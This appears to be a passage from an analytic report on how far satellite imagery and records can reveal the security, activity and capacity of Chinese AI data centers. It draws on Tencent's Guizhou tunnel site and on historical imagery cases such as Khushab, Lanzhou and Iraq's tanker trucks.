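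Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but not as strong as they may appear. Suppose a double fence, a guard post and a long approach road are each twice as likely at a protected site as at an ordinary one. If they were independent, seeing all three would raise the probability that a site is protected from 5% to 30%. But a security contractor may well install them as a package. If the package is three times as likely at a protected site, the probability rises only to 14%.

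### Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou

Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, has put part of a data center inside a hill in Gui'an, in the south-western province of Guizhou. The site, called Qixing ("seven stars"), covers about 51 hectares. The South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* describes more than 30,000 square metres of tunnels in a hill 100 m high. One side of the hill has five entrances, each about 15 m high with a large red metal gate. According to Chinese state television, the gates meet the highest standards of civil air defense.

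An analyst would have trouble judging the security of Tencent's site from above. A vertical doorway hardly shows from directly overhead. A satellite looking 30 degrees off vertical would see the 15 m high entrances shortened to about 7.5 m, or 25 pixels at 30 cm, but only if it passed on the side the doors face. The image might show that the gates are red and metallic, but not how large an explosion they could withstand. Tencent also restored the vegetation around the site so that it would blend in, according to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023).

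China Daily gives the data center's total capacity as 300,000 servers, with one-sixth of them in the tunnels. That leaves about 250,000 servers for the buildings outside, so it would be wrong to treat the whole campus as a bunker.

Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said the company was "building the safest data center in China" for its most vital data, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*. Vertiv, the American company whose Chinese business was the main electrical and mechanical contractor, describes the site as highly concealed, highly protected and highly secure in a case study, *腾讯贵安七星T-Block数据中心*. The concealment comes from the mountains, and the protection from the civil defense standard. Security measures include facial recognition, robots, an anti-drone system, and separate defenses for the network, the servers and the services that run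 on them.

Most of the security features an outsider could photograph protect the servers from destruction, while RAND's security levels concern theft. A gate that withstands a bomb does not stop someone from copying data over a network. Of the 38 ways RAND lists to attack a system and steal weights, only seven are forms of unauthorized physical access, and one of those involves devices kept elsewhere. The other 31 include stolen passwords, software flaws, compromised suppliers and bribed employees.

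The way Tencent runs the site also limits how much protection the hill provides. Shine's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou* reports that the tunnels need no staff day to day. That leaves fewer people inside who could tamper with a server, but engineers have to manage the machines remotely, and an attacker could try to use the same connection. Any servers that support WeChat also need a network connection to its users. In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to use off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

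Attackers could also compromise a facility through its suppliers. Vertiv says it did all the electrical and mechanical work in the tunnels, including the monitoring and security systems. Nothing suggests that Vertiv did this badly or dishonestly, but at SL5, RAND would accept hardware only from the AI company itself or an extremely reliable source. Satellite images could not show who installed the security systems.

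A buried site can be attacked through its computers. Iran's underground enrichment plant at Natanz had no direct internet connection, but the Stuxnet malware got in and damaged centrifuges. RAND includes Iran's nuclear program among its examples of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security.

Building a data center inside a hill does even less to protect some secrets than it does to protect model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Some of these can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and the people who know them may never visit the data center.

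### Appearances at other Chinese sites

Published work on Chinese AI data centers has concentrated on construction, power and chips, and Epoch AI's estimates don't depend on whether a site has a fence. But two other Chinese sites show how a facility's appearance could mislead observers about its security. Huawei's town-like data center, also in Gui'an, has European-style buildings, a clock tower and an arched bridge. When journalists visited the area in July 2026, street vendors were selling lunch to data center workers, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026). This relaxed setting doesn't show who can enter the server rooms. The location of Tencent's hillside site is hardly secret, since the journalists' news agency also published a photograph of it.

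The underwater data center off Hainan appears much better protected against physical intruders, who would have to dive to reach it, but being underwater does not protect it from attack over a network. Strider and SCSP report that it supports AI assistants that can handle about 7,000 conversations a second, and a system that answers the public must accept messages from outside.

### Grades, certificates and military ties

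Chinese records can document protections that images cannot show. The most relevant official system is the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which has had a basis in China's Cybersecurity Law since 2017. It sorts computer systems into five grades by how much harm damaging or disrupting them would cause. Operators register systems at grade 2 or above with the police, and systems at grade 3 or above need regular outside assessments.

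The grades partly overlap with RAND's levels. The national standard GB/T 22239-2019 describes grade 3 as protection against organised outside groups with considerable resources, and grade 4 as protection against state-level and hostile organisations. A grade 4 registration would therefore be much better evidence of protection against states than a double fence, but it would show only that the system has to meet a set of requirements, not that a capable attacker would fail. Each grade also applies to a computer system rather than a building, so one campus can hold systems with different grades, and a landlord's grade may not cover its tenant's servers.

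Certificates have a similar limit. Tencent's *Data Security* lists more than ten certifications and audits for its cloud service, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems Co, Ltd* describes another that builds on the same standard. These certificates show that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages security risks, but not that the tunnels at Gui'an, or any other particular hall, could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

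Procurement notices can name the equipment a buyer wants, such as cameras, door controls or encryption devices, and sometimes the grade the finished system must meet. They can also identify suppliers. C4ADS found defense and state-security contractors among the suppliers of China Telecom Xinjiang, which runs data centers in the region. A contract shows what a supplier agreed to deliver, but not whether staff configured the equipment correctly or left a door open.

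Military ties are easy to overinterpret. Strider and SCSP identified 318 companies, government bodies and research institutions that own, operate or supply technology to the AI data centers on their list. Adding the companies' direct parents brought the total to 856 organisations, and 88 of these had at least one tie to the Chinese military, the defense industry or an organisation under US restrictions.

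| Type of tie | Organisations | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 59 | For example, registration as a military supplier, or a US designation as a "Chinese military company" |
| Defense industry | 53 | For example, a procurement relationship with a state-owned arms company |
| US-restricted organisations | 29 | Being an owner, subsidiary, supplier or customer of one |

The three figures add up to 141 rather than 88 because some organisations have more than one kind of tie. The 88 are about 10% of all the organisations, but this does not mean that 10% of the data centers do military work. One large company can be involved in many sites, and a parent company's tie may be unrelated to its subsidiary's data center. A registered supplier might sell the military an ordinary service such as web hosting.

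A military tie is also weak evidence of strong security. It may give foreign intelligence services more reason to attack a site and the owner more reason to protect it, but it doesn't show whether the protection is adequate. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center advertises technology for the Chinese military, including drone development and military databases. Strider and SCSP found that in 2023 it used 49 software applications from foreign companies and only 11 from Chinese ones, so having military customers doesn't mean a center avoids foreign suppliers.

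People who work at a site could reveal more than any of these records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews relatively simple to set up for checking compliance with AI agreements. They are less sure how well these would work, since that depends on how many people are hiding something and how loyal or skilled at lying they are.

### A new fence around an old campus

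A change at a known site can be better evidence than a feature that was always there. Local building habits and the owner's usual style could explain a double fence that was there when a campus opened, but they are less likely to explain a second fence added three years later.

Continuing the invented example, suppose 40% of sites add a second fence when their owners upgrade them to resist state attackers, and 10% of other sites add one over the same period. From the same 5% starting point, a new second fence would raise the probability of such an upgrade to 17%, compared with 9.5% for a double fence of unknown age.

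But 10% may be too low. AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, writes that 84% of respondents to an industry survey had changed their physical security requirements in the previous 12 to 24 months. Stronger perimeters and access controls were among the most common changes. If 30% of ordinary Chinese sites added a second fence in the same period, a new second fence would raise the probability to only 6.6%.

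A new fence may also be temporary. At the Ajman data center, the Federation saw two fenced construction yards in May 2024, months before the company announced the project. Chinese campuses are often built in phases, so a fence that appears beside an operating hall may only enclose the next building site. The analyst would need later images to see whether the fence stays after construction ends.

The timing of a change is often uncertain too. Vantor's *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026) advertises regular images and software that can detect new activity and changed access routes around a site. Without such a service, an analyst has only whatever sharp images exist. Epoch AI's sharp images of Horinger are five or six months apart on average, so it could be difficult to connect a new fence with an event such as a new tenant's arrival.

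A change to only part of a campus would be more informative. If Huawei put a second fence and a separate gate around only the South Zone at Horinger, company style or local crime would not easily explain why it differed from the other two zones. The analyst would have good reason to think the South Zone held something Huawei considered more sensitive, or a customer with stricter rules, and could then search tenders and grade registrations for the cause.

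## How earlier readings of industrial construction from above turned out

Analysts have used overhead images to study missile bases, nuclear plants and prisons for more than 60 years. Inspectors, documents or later images revealed what was at some of these sites. Hardly any inferences about Chinese data centers have been checked in a comparable way, so the earlier cases help show which ones deserve confidence.

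### Launch sites, silos and detention camps

In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. A US National Intelligence Estimate from early 1960 projected 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The analysts had photographs of only part of the country and relied largely on judgments about Soviet industry and intentions.

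In August 1960, the first successful Corona spy satellite returned film of more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights had covered. The first Soviet long-range missile was so large that it had to travel by rail, which let analysts look for launch sites along railway lines. In September 1961, a new estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, when the true number was probably four.

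Satellites had photographed much of the area where launch sites could have been, so the analysts could conclude that the large missile force didn't exist. News-led searches for Chinese data centers don't cover the country this way.

Analysts outside government made a similar discovery in 2021. In June, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, identified about 120 apparent missile silos under construction near Yumen in Gansu. Within weeks, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists found more than 100 at a second field, according to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program*. Later counts, which included a third field in Inner Mongolia, reached about 320.

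The Yumen site was a missile silo field, though some Chinese commentators suggested it was a wind farm. The silos lay in a grid about 3 km apart, and many had dome-shaped shelters like those at a known Chinese missile training area. The Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military described three fields with at least 300 silos. In December 2025, the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them. An analyst who assumed in 2021 that every silo held a missile would have identified the sites correctly, but the missile estimate would still have been up to three times too high four years later.

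Megha Rajagopalan, Alison Killing and Christo Buschek reported in BuzzFeed News in 2020 that Baidu's maps had blank tiles over known detention camps in Xinjiang. They used other blank tiles as leads to find more camps. Because blank tiles also covered military bases and power stations, the journalists checked them against satellite images from other sources. They found 428 compounds that looked like prisons or detention camps, 268 of them new since 2017. Documents, academic research or visits by journalists supported the identification of 92 of the new compounds, but images were the only evidence for the other 176.

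Evidence from the ground was strong for the sites where it existed. The journalists interviewed 28 former detainees, and in 2021 Associated Press reporters toured a very large detention center in Dabancheng that researchers had already identified from images. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute separately listed more than 380 suspected facilities. Chinese officials replied that some of these were schools or public offices. Outsiders could not visit most of the listed sites to check.

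BuzzFeed News later used floor area and Chinese building standards for prisons to estimate that the compounds had room for about a million people. Like a data center's estimated power, this figure measured capacity and didn't show how many people were inside.

### Telling whether a nuclear plant was running

Nuclear plants are a closer comparison with data centers because many also release heat through cooling towers. In *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) examined whether commercial satellites could confirm that a country had stopped making material for nuclear weapons. They studied plutonium reactors and gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium by pumping it as a gas through membranes and turn more than 90% of their electricity into heat.

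Zhang and von Hippel's first method was to look for vapor above cooling towers. A declassified Corona image of Seversk, in Siberia, shows vapor inside the tops of towers about 30 m across in September 1971, when the reactors there were running. They calculated that at 20 °C and 80% humidity, the plume from such a tower would be 50 to 500 m long, depending on how fast the air mixed, but only 20 to 200 m long at 50% humidity. They expected a shutdown to be hard to confirm at Israel's Dimona reactor, which has a small fan-driven tower in dry desert air.

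Their second method used thermal infrared images. A warm object smaller than a pixel can still show up if it raises the pixel's average temperature enough:

area of object × temperature difference ≥ area of pixel × smallest detectable difference

The Landsat-5 satellite had thermal pixels 120 m wide and could detect temperature differences of 0.5 to 1 °C. A data hall with a roof of 5,000 square metres would fill only about a third of a pixel, so it would have to be about 1.4 to 2.9 °C warmer than its surroundings to be detected. But a roof that emits heat just 1.3% more readily than the ground looks about 1 °C warmer at the same temperature. Sun and wind cause further errors.

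Thermal imagery worked at a diffusion plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, which typically used about 1,000 MW and blew hot air out through roof vents. The roofs were clearly warm in an image from March 1994 but hard to make out in one from February 1991, probably because of the wind. A data hall sends most of its heat to chillers or cooling towers, so the heat of its roof should be a weaker sign of activity.

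A Landsat-7 image from July 1999 was inconclusive about a reactor of about 50 MW at Khushab in Pakistan, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab*. The reactor had probably been running since 1998.

A diffusion plant at Lanzhou, in Gansu, shows how the lack of a signal can mislead. Zhang and von Hippel estimated that it needed 86 MW, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Building 5 at Horinger. The plant did not show up in a thermal image from February 1989, but they allowed that it might have been running without giving off enough heat to detect. They were more confident about a 1 m resolution photograph from February 5, 2000, which showed plumes at a nearby coal-fired plant but no vapor above the diffusion plant's 16 cooling-tower cells. They concluded that the enrichment plant was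 not operating and listed it as shut down.

Hui Zhang later used Chinese sources to revise this history in *China’s Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (2017). According to Zhang, the plant switched from weapons uranium to reactor fuel around 1980 and closed on December 31, 2000, almost 11 months after the photograph. It may have been idle that morning or running at too low a level to produce visible vapor, so the photograph could not show that it had closed. Similarly, a single image of a data center without vapor or turning fans cannot show that the data center has closed.

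Visible vapor is better evidence of operation. In *Steam Emitted From Second Khushab Reactor Cooling Towers*, Brannan (2010) identified apparent steam over some fan blades in an image from December 31, 2009, and concluded that Khushab's second reactor had at least begun initial operation. His institute had judged from an image taken 252 days earlier that major construction was probably finished. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation similarly inferred from the large amount of water flowing out of a Chinese fast reactor plant that the reactor had started test operation.

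Vehicle counts have been less useful for predicting when a site will open. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran’s Nascent Centrifuge Factory* describes a 2021 study in which software counted vehicles in 84 satellite images of an underground site at Natanz. The number rose ninefold in the three months after construction began, then fell in the spring. Partly for this reason, the analysts thought the site was mostly complete and might begin operating in 18 to 24 months. Images from 2025 still showed construction there.

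An operator could also hide the heat by pumping it into a large body of water, which Wasil and colleagues list as a way to conceal a data center. Zhang and von Hippel calculated that a river flowing at 1,200 cubic metres per second could dilute the warm water from a 1,000 MW source enough to hide it from the best civilian thermal sensor of the time. By the same calculation, a 100 MW data center would need about 120 cubic metres per second. Using a river this way would remove the need for cooling towers that analysts could count, but few sites in dry Inner Mongolia have a large enough river nearby.

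### Estimating a reactor's power from its cooling towers

Khushab has four reactors that make plutonium for weapons. A dispute over the second shows how analysts can use cooling equipment to correct a bad estimate of a reactor's power. In *Second, Much Larger Plutonium Production Reactor*, Albright and Brannan (2006) saw a round metal structure in an image of the unfinished building and took it for the reactor vessel. From its diameter, they estimated that the reactor could produce more than 1,000 MW of heat, about 20 times as much as the first reactor.

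Cochran (2006), in *What is the Size of Khushab II?*, agreed that a reactor's power can be estimated from the size of its vessel, but thought the earlier estimate was based on the wrong object. The structure in the image was about 5 m across. An early 42 MW Canadian reactor has a vessel 2.7 m across inside a shielded space of about 5.3 m, so the structure at Khushab could be part of the shielding rather than the vessel. Cochran estimated the reactor's power at 40 to 100 MW.

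He also said that the size of the cooling system would settle the dispute. If Pakistan built 8 to 16 fan-driven cooling cells of about 70 square metres each, the reactor would probably produce 50 to 100 MW. A 1,000 MW reactor would need much larger cooling equipment, such as two towers 30 metres across.

The finished cooling towers supported Cochran's estimate. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010) noted that they resembled those of the first reactor, which suggested comparable power. In *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis*, Patton (2012) used the horizontal area of the towers to estimate the power of each of the three completed reactors at 40 to 90 MW. If that range is right, the 2006 estimate was at least 11 times too high.

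Patton's method is close to the one that Epoch AI uses for data centers:

| | Khushab reactors | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| What analysts measure | Horizontal area of the cooling towers | Number and diameter of fans, and floor area of the cooling units |
| Uncertainty | 40 to 90 MW, or a factor of 1.5 either side of 60 MW | A factor of 1.4 for 80% of Epoch AI's estimates |
| Ground truth | No official power figures | Permits and company figures at some American sites |
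| Output per megawatt | Nearly fixed by physics | 189 to 1,175 H100e, depending on the chips |

In both cases, estimating power from cooling tower size gives something closer to an upper limit than to a measurement. The first Khushab reactor has a cooling tower of about 580 square metres. Soviet figures from the 1950s, which Cochran cites, imply that it can remove 54 to 67 MW of heat, while the reactor probably produces 40 to 50 MW. The capacity of Google's cooling towers in Omaha exceeds the servers' estimated power by an even larger margin.

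A later dispute also concerned spare capacity. In Defense News' *Fourth Pakistani Reactor Meets Long Term Goal* (2015), the Pakistani analyst Mansoor Ahmed called it speculative to infer from additional cooling towers that the newer reactors were more powerful. Extra towers could be spares or help on hot days, and nobody outside Pakistan can determine whether the reactors are more powerful without official figures.

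The number of fans is a poor guide to power when cooling designs differ. Each of the eight cells at the first Khushab reactor can remove about 7 or 8 MW of heat, according to the Soviet figures. Epoch AI's model gives about 15 MW per fan at Omaha. An analyst who applied the Omaha figure to Khushab would estimate 120 MW, more than twice the reactor's probable power.

Analysts have also mistaken other equipment for cooling towers at both nuclear sites and data centers. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Newly Identified Heavy Water Plant* reidentified three objects near Khushab, which the institute had first taken for cooling towers, as probable water tanks with stirrers. Epoch AI mistook condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center for cooling towers.

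Nuclear analysts can estimate output from power more reliably than data center analysts can. Zhang and von Hippel write that a 30 MW reactor could make enough plutonium for one bomb in a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets that amount at 8 kg, which works out to about 0.27 kg per megawatt. Albright and Brannan's figures imply at least 0.2 kg. Computing capacity per megawatt varies far more because it depends on the chips.

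### From buildings to national output

Estimates of China's total plutonium production differ considerably, even with a nearly fixed amount of plutonium per megawatt. In 2017, Zhang put the country's stock of weapons plutonium at 2.3 to 3.5 tons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Estimates of Chinese Pu and HEU Production* gives an earlier production estimate of 2 to 5 tons. The upper figure allows for a much larger reactor at Guangyuan, in Sichuan.

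Much of the remaining uncertainty is about when the reactors ran and at what power. NSI's *China's Historical Plutonium Production* revised Zhang's estimate of total production from 3,450 to 5,200 kg. It changed his assumptions about how much production fell after 1979 and when the Guangyuan plant stopped making plutonium for weapons. A data center's annual computing output also depends on its operating history.

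Recent images have not established the Guangyuan reactor's current purpose. Zhang writes that decommissioning began after 1990. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China’s Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* says the reactor could operate again, but calls this highly uncertain.

Estimating a uranium plant's output from the size of its building can mislead analysts. American analysts who studied U-2 photographs of Lanzhou in 1963 and 1964 at first thought the plant was too small to make uranium for weapons, according to the encyclopedia article *Lanzhou uranium enrichment plant*. It began producing such uranium in January 1964, and China tested its first nuclear bomb that October.

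Zhang (2015), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, had better information and used roof area more successfully. He estimated the output of newer plants by scaling from the roof area of plants whose capacity was known or reported. The table uses separative work units (SWU), which measure how much enrichment a plant does.

| Plant | Floor area | Capacity per year | Capacity per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
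| Lanzhou, gaseous diffusion | 36,300 m² | 0.3 million SWU | 8 SWU |
| Lanzhou 1, Russian centrifuges | 25,600 m² | 0.5 million SWU | 20 SWU |
| Lanzhou 2, Chinese centrifuges | 18,750 m² | 0.5 million SWU | 27 SWU |
| Hanzhong 4, Chinese centrifuges in double-height stacks | 18,000 m² | 1.2 million SWU | 67 SWU |

The last plant has slightly less floor area than the one above it but more than twice the estimated capacity. An earlier public estimate put its capacity at only 0.25 million SWU. Zhang learned from Chinese nuclear experts that its centrifuges stood in stacks twice as high as those at Lanzhou, which satellite images could not show because the roof covered them. He estimated China's total civilian capacity at 4.5 million SWU a year, about twice the World Nuclear Association's figure of 2.2 million.

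Zhang's forecast for a fourth centrifuge plant at Lanzhou was fairly accurate. In 2015, when half of the building was complete, he expected a capacity of 1.2 million SWU and full operation by the end of the year. He later reported that a first phase of about 1.1 million SWU started in 2016.

Heat would have been an even worse guide to enrichment capacity than roof area when China switched from diffusion to centrifuges. A centrifuge plant uses roughly a tenth as much electricity per SWU as a diffusion plant, so the first centrifuge plant at Lanzhou needed only about 6 to 17 MW, compared with 71 to 86 MW for the diffusion plant it replaced. An analyst who judged output by heat would have thought enrichment had fallen by at least three-quarters, when capacity had doubled. Someone judging a data center's computing capacity by its heat could make the same mistake if its operator installed more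 efficient chips.

### Empty tunnels and tanker trucks

In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri, northwest of the Yongbyon nuclear center. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* explains that the amount of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor, and that dams and a pipeline looked like parts of a cooling system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* adds reports of a high-voltage line and a large military force around the site. A South Korean lawmaker predicted that the facility would eventually supply enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

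Before any inspection took place, Quinones objected in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that the country used underground facilities for many purposes. A former State Department official who had often visited North Korea, he urged the United States to insist on an inspection before drawing conclusions.

Fourteen Americans visited in May 1999 and measured all the underground areas of the main complex. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) records that they found a large, nearly finished excavation, mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. They also saw the dams under construction and an electrical substation. The US government concluded that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor like the one at Yongbyon and poorly designed for separating plutonium from used fuel.

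The lack of equipment was weak evidence by itself. A State Department spokesman said construction had not reached the stage when equipment would normally arrive, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). The shape and size of the tunnels were more informative, but only people inside could measure them. A year later, a second team found the site still unfinished and empty, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

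Getting this ground truth took months of negotiation. North Korea first demanded $300 million for access. It later received 600,000 tons of food aid, although the United States described its food aid as purely humanitarian, according to the Arms Control Association.

American analysts made a more serious mistake about Iraq. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate said Iraq probably had 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons agents. Part of the evidence was satellite imagery of tanker trucks near ammunition bunkers. Analysts thought the trucks were there to decontaminate the area after a leak. Secretary of State Colin Powell showed an image of such a truck to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

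A presidential commission found in 2005 that the analysts had relied too heavily on the trucks, which could also have carried water for fighting fires. The analysts had also noticed more activity at the bunkers in 2002 but did not realise that satellites were photographing the sites more often. A researcher who buys more images of Chinese data centers could likewise mistake the extra coverage for faster construction.

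The tunnels, dams and trucks were all real, but analysts treated a possible use of each as the likely one, even though each also had ordinary uses. The clues also weren't independent. A dam looks like part of a cooling system only to someone who already suspects a reactor, and a tanker beside a bunker looks sinister only to someone who thinks the bunker holds chemical weapons.

A building's purpose can remain uncertain even at a well-known nuclear site. Analysts first feared that new construction at Khushab was another reactor, and then that it was a plant for extracting tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons. In *Khushab Update*, Burkhard, Lach and Pabian (2017) concluded from newer images that the construction was probably a coal-fired power plant.

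A site's purpose is easier to infer when the site has features with few other uses. Analysts tracking China's warhead plants, for example, match documents with structures such as blast chambers and compare them with similar facilities in other countries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). AI data centers have no feature as distinctive as a blast chamber.

None of these mistakes required a decoy, but decoys could cause more. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports that Russia and Ukraine have used inflatable and wooden tanks to fool sensors, and that Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on runways.

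### Chip plants in Shenzhen

In May 2025, the Financial Times combined satellite images with other sources in a report on three chip plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, where construction had moved quickly since 2022. It reported that Huawei ran one of the plants to make advanced chips for phones and AI, and linked the other two to SiCarrier, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and SwaySure, which makes memory chips. Huawei denied ties to those two companies.

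The images showed the plants' locations, sizes and approximate construction dates. People familiar with the project described the plants' links to Huawei and what they were meant to produce. An analyst with only the images could probably have recognised large industrial buildings, but not determined who controlled them or what kind of chips they would make.

Neither source could show how many working chips the plants would produce. That depends partly on yield, the share of chips that work. A plant with a 60% yield makes three times as many working chips from the same number of silicon wafers as an identical plant with a 20% yield. The size of Huawei's new plant is therefore weak evidence of how many Ascend chips are available to Chinese data centers.

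Satellite images can also miss important equipment inside buildings. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The machine nearly filled a factory floor, but Reuters relied on people who knew about the project.

### Implications for data center claims

Past cases suggest that analysts can be most confident about where a building stands, when it went up and what equipment is outside, though they can still misidentify the equipment. The ring at Khushab was a real object of roughly the size that Albright and Brannan measured, but it probably wasn't the reactor vessel.

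A clear sign of heat is stronger evidence that a building is active than a lack of heat is that it is idle. A researcher claiming that a Chinese data hall is idle should have several images from different days, preferably with a similar building running nearby. The Lanzhou photograph had a useful comparison but covered only one morning.

Claims about a facility's output need evidence of what technology is inside and how much the owner uses it. The physicist Hui Zhang makes this point about China's warhead plants in *Deep in China’s Mountains, a Nuclear Revival Takes Shape*, where he says analysts can see the plants expand but don't know how many warheads they have produced. For a data center, the missing evidence would include records of chip purchases and electricity use.

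Identifying a building's purpose usually requires a source other than the image, unless the building has features that make other uses unlikely. A tender or a statement from a tenant would be better evidence that a hall is used to train AI models than another satellite image.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases because they are not a random sample. Analysts are more likely to publish a discovery than a failed search, and governments keep most of their results secret. Famous mistakes such as the one in Iraq lead to official inquiries, but a wrong guess about an ordinary factory may never be discovered.
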